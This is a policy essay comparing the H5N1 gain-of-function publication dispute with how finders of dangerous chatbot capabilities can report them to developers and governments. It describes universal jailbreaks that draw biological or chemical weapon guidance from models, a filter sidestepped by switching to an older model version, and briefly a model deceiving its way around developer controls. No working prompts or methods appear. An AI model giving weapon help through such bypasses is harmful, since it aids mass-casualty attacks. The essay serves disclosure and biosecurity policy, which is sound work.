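The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the NIH, which asked the NSABB for advice in October 2011, according to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017). Kawaoka had submitted his paper to *Nature*, and the board reviewed the two together. The government asked how others might misuse the results, what the risks and benefits of publishing were, and how the authors should communicate their work. Board members read both manuscripts and spoke to both lead authors. All 23 then voted for redaction, as Holtcamp reported in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

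The board advised the authors to publish their general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted them to explain the purpose of the research, its possible health benefits and the safety precautions. The official statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), along with an article by board members explaining their reasoning.

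The members argued that publishing the conclusion without the details would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the risk. Governments could prepare for a natural pandemic once they knew that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The details, however, might help a person, an organisation or a government to make a similar virus, and the members feared a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

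They worried mainly about deliberate misuse, but also that more laboratories would take up the work and that a virus might escape from one of them. Butler reported this second concern in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

The board could only advise. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted its recommendations and passed them to the authors and editors in December as non-binding requests. The department had no authority over journals. In 2005 it had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper on how an attacker might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway. The Georgetown University professors John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin argued that the H5N1 recommendation did not violate the First Amendment because it was only a request, according to *Balancing scientific freedom and national security*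 (2012).

This time the journals and both research groups cooperated. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days. They later extended the pause informally until January 2013.

### A promise without a delivery system

The editors of *Science* made their cooperation conditional on a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work. *Nature* also agreed to redact only if the government created a way to share the full paper. Officials said in December that they were working on one.

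According to the Congressional Research Service, someone would have to define the restricted information, store it, vet the people who asked for it, and punish anyone who passed it on. The system would also have to work across borders, since many of the people who needed the details were abroad. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to take this on.

Export controls made it harder to share the details with a limited group. US rules restrict the transfer abroad of certain information about dangerous pathogens, but they exempt fundamental research that scientists share openly. When the scientists agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reported that US and Dutch controls took effect while publication was on hold, so the scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues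 overseas. Under the US rules, even sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

The same problem arose when the board met again in March. International experts could read the revised papers only because the US and Dutch governments issued special licences. The experts received paper copies and had to return them. The decision to restrict the information had made it harder to share with the foreign health officials who were supposed to receive it.

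Federal policy offered little help. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 presidential directive under which the government could leave fundamental research open or classify it, with nothing in between. Classifying the H5N1 research was impractical because the scientists had done the work in the open. The United States also had no power to classify the Dutch research.

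Redaction also put a diplomatic agreement at risk. In 2011 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed that countries supplying virus samples from bird flu outbreaks to foreign laboratories should share in the benefits of the resulting research. If the United States withheld results from those countries, they might stop sending samples.

### The WHO recommends full publication

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction would not work for them, because public health needs were urgent and nobody could quickly build a lawful way to distribute the details. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details.

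The group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public. Its advice deserves more weight on the scientific value of the results than on the risk of misuse, because most participants were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the WHO had asked the group to leave the wider social debate for later. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB and attended the meeting, was reportedly disappointed.

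The US government still officially supported redaction. But on 29 February Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that had funded the experiments, announced that the government would ask the board to look again, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*.

### The reversal

The NSABB met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It questioned the authors and heard from health officials, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. Members also received a classified briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

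In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not give anyone the immediate means to cause harm. They judged that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation.

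The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's airborne virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that his paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted the paper's benefits. A virus evolving in nature might take another path, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract health workers from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus before it spread widely. The dissenters accepted Kawaoka's paper because his group had used less virulent strains.

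Fouchier told reporters that the board had misunderstood how deadly his virus was because the first manuscript had not made clear that the ferrets infected through the air survived. Yong explained in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (2012) that the revised version made this clear. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication if the papers had been resubmitted unchanged. However, the ferrets' survival did not prove that the virus would be mild in people, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) noted that direct infection with high doses could kill the animals.

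Even the majority said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* suggested that this referred to an additional result that Fouchier had mentioned at the meeting but left out of the manuscript.

The health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

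### Whether officials steered the board

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused officials of planning the March meeting in a way that led to the reversal. His letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, soon leaked. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he wrote that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not alleging a sinister motive. Osterholm directs the university centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but *Nature* also obtained the letter.

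He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, and so had an interest in the decision. He also complained that nobody who worked in front-line bird-flu surveillance had described whether the data would help. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

Patterson denied that the NIH had wanted a particular result. In her reply, reported in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that members had received a draft agenda a week before the meeting and that she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also wrote that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance work, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. She added that the board had a new question to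 answer because it was judging revised papers.

Neither letter shows that officials set out to obtain a particular vote. Osterholm's point about independence is harder to dismiss, since the NIH had funded both experiments and organised the meeting that judged them. The most important influence on the vote may have been the officials' statement that legal and security obstacles had ruled out "a sharing system for only some people and not others", as Michael Imperiale, another board member, described it to NPR. That removed the option the whole board had chosen in December, and members had no independent adviser to tell them whether it was really impossible.

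### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to *Science*. H5 bird-flu viruses were on a European Union list of goods and technology with possible military uses, and the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript outside the EU required an export permit. Enemark describes this as the first time a European government had demanded such a permit before a scientist could submit a paper to an international journal. Deliberately exporting the information without a permit was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

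Fouchier argued that his work was basic research and so exempt. After the government held a meeting in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits, he applied for a permit under protest. He received it on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper later that year.

His employer challenged the requirement in court, and in September 2013 a district court sided with the government. It ruled that the study went beyond what was already public and that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. It also rejected the idea that scientists could decide for themselves whether their research qualified for the exemption. An appeal court dismissed the case in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right to demand a permit, because Fouchier had received his and so had no loss to remedy.

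Enemark thinks the Dutch government had too few choices, since it could only block the paper or let it appear in full. Enemark proposes a permit to send the full findings to named scientists who need them, which would have filled the gap in the American plan. But under this proposal the government would also send the findings to every country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and with so many recipients the details would be hard to keep restricted.

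### Three explanations for the failure

After commissioning their own assessment of the risks and benefits, *Nature*'s editors came to reject redaction in principle and decided not to remove key details from future papers or limit access to selected readers. This position is strongest if the benefits depend on wide access to the details and withholding them does little to stop misuse.

The evidence for both premises is mixed. Laboratories in many countries might have used the mutation data, but Keim doubted that anyone could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it. Vaccine researchers could have worked from restricted copies. Fouchier argued that people who wanted to misuse the methods could already find them elsewhere. Enemark replies that a paper gathers scattered information into one clear account, so its readers need less time and skill. If so, redaction would be more effective against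 the less expert attackers who worried Lewis and colleagues, although such people might struggle to use even the full paper.

The board never adopted the principle that scientists should publish everything. In March it still wanted some information withheld and asked the government to build a secure way to share sensitive results. A year later, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let researchers withhold the genetic sequence of the supposedly new botulinum toxin. Six scientists, including NSABB members from both sides of the Fouchier vote, discussed that decision in an editorial, *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). They concluded that redaction was feasible for some publishers, according to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. Redaction still had a drawback, since other laboratories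 later had trouble checking the toxin claims.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the information was already too widely known to contain. He believed the experiments should never have received funding, but told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. When the board reversed itself, he said "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified", as Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

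Timing mattered, but the details had not spread as widely as Ebright's argument implies. Six months after the Malta talk, much of the press still believed the airborne virus killed ferrets as readily as the wild one. Journalists who had seen the full paper would have been less likely to make that mistake. Earlier review could have given the authors and the NIH time to agree on what to say in Malta. It would not have solved the export-control problem, because research loses its exemption whenever scientists accept restrictions on publication for security reasons, even if they agree to them before the first experiment.

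Imperiale and Berns both named the missing delivery system as a major reason for the reversal. Their accounts are credible because they were present, but the board's formal findings do not list it among the reasons to publish. It also cannot explain the whole result, because the six dissenters had no delivery system either and voted to withhold Fouchier's data completely. Without a system, the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding everything, and the clearer account of the virus's lethality then persuaded most members to choose publication.

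The WHO meeting took place only eight weeks after officials announced the plan for restricted access, which left little time to settle security rules and agreements with other countries. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vetted scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens. Restricted-access schemes later worked in other fields. The H5N1 plan therefore seems to have failed mainly because nobody had prepared a way to carry it out before the papers arrived.

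### What carries over to a chatbot

The virologist could make a similar mistake if she announced her finding before deciding how to get the details to the people who need them.

| | The H5N1 papers | A hosted chatbot | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the exposure? | No, once a paper is public | The developer can change the model or its filters | No, because people keep their copies |
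| What does it take to repeat the result? | A secure laboratory, animals and trained staff | An account and a few minutes | A download and a suitable computer |
| Who needs the full details? | Flu laboratories and health agencies in many countries | Mainly the developer | Mainly people who can build defences |

Keeping a finding private can achieve more for a hosted model than it did for the H5N1 papers. *Science* and *Nature* delayed the papers for months, but the virus remained just as dangerous, and no developer could release a safer version of it. If the virologist keeps her method private for a week, the model's developer may be able to block it before attackers learn of it. With an open-weight model, a delay gives other people time to prepare but does not change the copies already in use.

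The headline claim needs more care than it did in 2011. The NSABB could treat the conclusion as fairly safe and the method as dangerous because getting from one to the other took a great deal of laboratory work, and nobody in Fouchier's audience could quickly repeat his experiment. The virologist used ordinary questions, so her conclusion gives away much of the method. If she told a conference which chatbot had helped her and with which virus, hundreds of people could try the same questions that evening.

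The same ease of repetition helps reviewers. The NSABB had to judge Fouchier's virus from a manuscript, and an unclear passage about dead ferrets may have influenced its first vote. A reviewer with access to the chatbot can ask it the questions and correct a similar misunderstanding within hours.

The virologist also needs to reach fewer people, because one developer can change a hosted model. The H5N1 plan required a way to share details with scientists and health officials around the world. Export rules may still apply if she sends detailed output about a dangerous pathogen to a company or colleague abroad, or shows it to a foreign engineer in her own country. She should ask her university's export-control office before sharing it.

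Like the NSABB, anyone who asks a finder to stay silent will probably have to rely on voluntary cooperation. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* cooperated in return for a promise that the government could not keep, and *Nature* then refused to make the same bargain again. A developer or government that wants a finder to wait should therefore be able to say who will receive the details and when the recipients will act on them.

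## Telling the developer first

Security researchers usually tell the vendor first, and the case for doing the same with a dangerous chatbot has four premises:

1. The developer can confirm the finding from its own logs.
2. The developer can act faster than anyone else.
3. Telling the developer spreads the hazard less than telling anyone else.
4. The developer will act.

If the developer hosts the model, the premises about logs, speed and secrecy are roughly true. Developers vary widely in whether they act on a finding, and a finder has few ways of knowing in advance whether a particular one will.

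### Confirming, fixing and keeping the secret

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a developer can't always confirm a report by entering the finder's prompt. Brown and Jaycox (2024), who both worked at Google, described the trouble this caused there in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Even with a well-written report and a screen recording, staff sometimes failed to reproduce the behaviour. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models also responded differently, and a problem could disappear and come back as the company adjusted a model.

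Logs avoid much of this difficulty. If the developer has kept the conversation, it can read what the model wrote. It may also be able to see whether other people have been asking the same questions, which the virologist can't find out. But the staff who handle reports may not have ready access to the logs. In late 2024 Google was still looking for ways to collect the technical details it needed without compromising users' privacy. The virologist can help by noting the date, the time, her account and the exact name of the model. The developer will still need a biologist to check the answers, because even a perfect log can't show that they are correct.

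Only the developer can change a hosted model's filters, but people disagree about how quickly it can do so. Google has argued that fixing bypasses takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. The two positions are compatible, since a company can block one class of bypasses quickly and still need years to make a model resist them all. The virologist's finding poses a different problem because she used no bypass. The developer would have to make the model refuse questions it now answers, and some legitimate biologists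 would lose answers they need.

A fix may also leave other versions of the product unchanged. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When reporters for The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* then asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it had deliberately designed the switch because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

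Reporting to the developer reveals little that it could not have discovered alone, because it already has the model. But the details may spread further than the finder expects. People who join Anthropic's biology bounty agree that the company may store, share or publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. The company also asks people who email it about safety problems to include enough detail to replicate them, so the first message to a shared inbox would contain the method. The virologist could instead send the main claim with some of the evidence, and ask for a secure way to send the rest. A sensible reply would also confirm that somebody reads the inbox.

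### What a finder meets at each company

Even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many harmful questions, in this case about dangerous biology. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary contest into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which set out the earlier contest's terms in April, required a single prompt, entered in a new chat, to get answers to all five of the company's test questions without triggering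 moderation.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works much the same way. The cyber programme Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the June shutdown is much less restrictive.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Confidentiality | NDA; the April terms covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications | NDA covers every bypass, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents | No NDA; the finder may publish after coordinating the timing |
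| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Who judges severity | OpenAI | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the government had just intervened over a cyber bypass. That is plausible, though there is also a practical reason to be stricter about biology. Nobody can patch people against a virus the way they can patch a software flaw that a bypass exposes.

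Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two private bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies' own pages mention only biological threats, so neither bounty would cover a chemist with a similar finding. The virologist would not qualify either, because both companies pay people to defeat a safeguard, and she found that no safeguard blocked her.

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which the virologist could try. At its launch in March, the bounty excluded jailbreaks, but OpenAI (2026) said it might reward other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and the company could take specific steps to fix them.

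At Anthropic she has more choices than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. They write that someone outside the bounties has no safe way to report a bypass of this kind, but anyone can submit a universal bypass in biology through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues, and the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty give a different one. She could use either address for a finding that involved no bypass.

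It is less clear what the researcher would get in return. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and not to sue people who act in good faith, but it excludes tests of the model's answers from the scope. It supports researchers' right to publish and to report similar flaws to other companies, but it also asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission, so a researcher who complies could wait indefinitely.

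Google pays for security flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite. Google kept the exclusion when it relaunched the programme in October 2025, saying that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

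Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to explain the method, and they received no acknowledgement. A separate form for reporting illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. For the bugs it does accept, Google restricts publication less than the biology bounties do. Brown and Jaycox summed up its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google does ask for reasonable notice before publication.

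SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, likewise excludes these reports from its paid bounty. xAI gave security researchers an email address for its AI safety team in its instructions to them, and it states on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously." In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know whether to keep waiting or warn somebody else.

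Meta also leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They cite summer 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Those grades cover much more than how companies handle outside reports.

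### Why a company might prefer not to know

A written warning can become evidence in court. Legal scholars pointed out in 2024 that fear of lawsuits might deter developers from documenting their models' risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same fear may lead companies to avoid acknowledging reports. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favor of it in April 2026 and retreated after a public backlash, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

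This shows that at least one large developer wanted protection from such lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report because of them. Staying silent would also be legally risky, because the finder keeps a dated copy of the warning and an automated reply suggests that it arrived.

The effect on reputation is easier to see. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it could point to a bug bounty in which about 100,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,000 hours, had produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks, as SC Media reported. A company that advertises such a result has a reason to classify the next bypass as less than universal. The biology bounties add a financial reason, because the company that grades a submission also pays for it.

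Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer deliberately marking a submission down. Outsiders would struggle to find one, because Anthropic's biology rubric is internal and participants who dispute a grade can't show the submission to an independent expert without permission. Users of the forum Hacker News made a similar complaint about OpenAI's contest, and one wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

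The companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Anyone with an account can get a chatbot to write something alarming, and it takes an expert to tell whether the text would help an attacker. Google's programme, which excludes jailbreaks, received more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year, and only about one in six led to a change. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI that are submitted to its security bounty. OpenAI excludes bypasses that produce only rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine.

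Google's point about numbers is also realistic. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models just by combining public techniques. If Anthropic paid its maximum reward for a hundred of these, it would owe $3.5 million, even though many might be variations on one idea.

Early publication is a more serious danger than sending the developer too many reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that attackers could use a published bypass to collect dangerous information until the developer blocked it. Some finders already post their discoveries on X, so a company has good grounds to insist on silence while it works on a fix. It could also argue for keeping the method private afterwards, since the same technique may work on a rival's model. Neither argument justifies permanently hiding that a bypass existed or how long the company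 took to close it.

Strict terms can also drive finders away. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

### Testers under contract

Unlike the virologist, David Relman was hired by an AI company to test its chatbot before release. Telling the developer first is part of a contracted tester's job, but deciding what to do next is difficult if the developer's response seems inadequate.

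The company added some safeguards after Relman's tests, but he told The New York Times they were insufficient. His confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot, so readers learned that some company's product had described a biological attack, but not whether they could buy it. Withholding the name sensibly kept the method secret, but it also spared the company any pressure from customers who might have wanted to know.

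Relman may have been wrong about the safeguards, since a developer can have protections that a tester never sees. Companies also need some confidentiality before they let outsiders examine an unreleased product. But when only the developer and a tester bound by confidentiality know the facts, no independent person can settle their disagreement.

FAR.AI, an established organisation that tests models for many developers, has similar trouble, although Gleave also has personal contacts at other developers. He says the companies listen, but they dispute how serious the findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act on any particular finding. A tester has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, and can use it to ask for the right to report an unresolved danger to a named government agency.

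### Proposed repairs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Testers would have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. They could also notify governments, and other developers whose models had the same weakness. These terms would protect the method and the output, the two most hazardous layers of a finding, and eventually let testers release the headline claim with some of the evidence. Such an NDA would have let Relman take his doubts to a government agency without giving a newspaper anything an attacker could use.

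They also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a biologist or security expert to predict the result. Ideally, a finder could then appeal to an independent specialist. If the company overruled the specialist, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and the company would count it in its published statistics. A list of exactly which biological answers earn the top grade would show attackers what to look for, so developers need to write the rules with some care. Anthropic has reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the criteria without them, as it has done in draft for cyber bypasses.

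A deadline would prevent an open-ended wait. In cybersecurity, researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing and could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime. Given Millett's doubts about fixed publication dates in biology, a safer rule would let the finder tell more trusted people once the deadline passed, starting with a government or other developers. This would still give the company a reason to hurry, without revealing the finding to attackers.

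Finders also need protection from the companies they report to. Probing a chatbot for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, so an honest tester may risk a ban or a lawsuit. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends extending safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing and reporting, to people who test AI models under agreed rules. Software companies already make such promises. Anthropic's promise covers security research that follows its guidelines, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.

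A safe harbour for dangerous capabilities would have to be narrow enough that someone seeking a weapon could not claim to be a tester. Anthropic's existing conditions for security research already require the researcher to go no further than necessary to prove the flaw exists, and that rule would help here. The virologist would have to stop once she had a few convincing answers, and not ask the chatbot to finish the protocol. Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it and can't prevent a prosecution.

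### When the developer cannot fix it

Sometimes the developer told first can fully fix its own model and still leave most of the danger in place. After the report that led to Fable 5's shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 alone would have done little to stop an attacker.

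The virologist may face the same problem if several chatbots give equally good answers. The companies that receive reports don't pass them on to other groups by default, as *FLARE-AI* points out, so the finder has to warn everyone. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people to send a separate report to each affected service. She can send each developer the headline claim and let it test its own model, because putting her questions to every chatbot herself would break more terms of use and produce more hazardous text.

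If she submits the finding to a private bounty first, the NDA may stop her from warning the other companies. An ordinary safety inbox pays nothing, but she can use it without signing an agreement.

Developers could also warn one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members share. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader system in which developers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contributed information would receive it. That rule gives companies a reason to join, but it is a poor way to distribute urgent warnings, because a company that refuses to take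 part may be selling the same capability to millions of people.

The case for telling the developer first is much weaker with an open-weight model, because the developer can fix only the next release. The virologist should still tell the developer, but she gains little by waiting for a reply before telling others. Companies that run the model on their own servers can add filters for their customers, and vaccine researchers and DNA-screening companies can start work on defences.

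## Telling a government

In early 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes contained ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. According to The New York Times, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had questioned the chatbot and packed the box.

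Accounts differ on which chatbot it was. The Times names ChatGPT, while *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) names Claude. The Times is probably right, because its reporters spoke to Esvelt. Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, was testing models for Anthropic that year, which may explain the confusion.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, heard about the test before the White House did. The order is clearer for Gryphon's other work. Casagrande (2023) recalled in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that Anthropic first approached his company, which began working with developers in February. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the company had added protections to its models, briefed US officials, and started a trial scheme to share such findings with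 other AI companies. Fox News reported that he also said "private action is not enough". The developer therefore heard first, then officials and other developers, and then the public.

In a written statement for a Senate forum that December, Casagrande made public the main claim and some of the evidence. His team had asked the models several dozen questions, each at least ten times. The models answered almost all of them correctly at least some of the time, and versions meant to simulate the models of several months or a year earlier did much worse. He named no pathogens and quoted no prompts. He also described a RAND experiment in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a language model planned the operational side better than teams with only the internet, but their science was no better. RAND's full report, published the next month, found no statistically significant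 difference in how workable the plans were.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for stronger biological safeguards. It led to a 2024 framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders and customers. The briefing may have helped bring this about, though Anthropic and others were giving officials similar warnings. A chatbot developer could not have imposed such a rule on the DNA industry.

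The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration had revoked the order and cast doubt on the screening policy. Nearly three years after the briefing, ChatGPT still discussed details of the same lethal virus when Times reporters tried a standard jailbreak.

### What a government can add

If the virologist tells only the developer, its staff can search their logs for similar questions, but they can't find out whether an intelligence agency has seen a group trying to obtain the same virus. Rebecca Hersman points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that information about how hostile groups pursue such capabilities is held in classified systems. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. If an intelligence agency did find such a group, the virologist's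 result would become urgent, even though nobody had measured the uplift.

A health agency can warn hospitals, vaccine researchers and DNA-synthesis companies without telling them which chatbot prompted the warning. Government scientists can run their own tests on the model and competing models, using knowledge they could not safely give to a company. An official can also contact several developers at once, including any that would send only an automated reply to a stranger.

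Some governments can also force a company to act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market, and in June the US government made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline. A government without such power can still give a company reason not to ignore a report.

### Where a finder can report

Anyone can write to a government agency, but a reporting channel is more useful if the agency has said what it wants to hear about and has to do something with what it receives. The main government channels as of December 2026 compare as follows.

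| Recipient | Can an outsider use it? | What it covers | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | By writing to it, though it mainly deals with developers | Security risks from advanced models, including biological ones | Nothing automatic |
| UK AI Security Institute | By writing to it | Similar risks | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches, serious incidents, and risks flagged by a scientific panel | The office may investigate |
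| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The office may review a public report |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | The reporting duty is the developer's | Critical safety incidents | From January 2027, developers must report within 72 hours |
| CISA and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Yes, through CISA | Software flaws | CISA checks the flaw and works with the vendor |

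California comes closest to giving the virologist a way to report. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. But three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm: deaths or injuries after somebody steals or tampers with a model's parameters, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

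With that fourth kind, California's legislators counted a warning sign as an incident before anyone had been hurt, but they did not do the same for a chatbot that gives expert help with a virus. The office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so it could legally leave the virologist's message unread.

She might have more luck with California's attorney general. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the developer had announced that its chatbot could not give this sort of help, her transcripts would be evidence that the claim was false. The attorney general could then sue, unless the company made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

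New York's law also ties reporting to incidents, and it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but both deadlines apply to developers. If a developer decides the virologist's report is not an incident, neither deadline starts to run.

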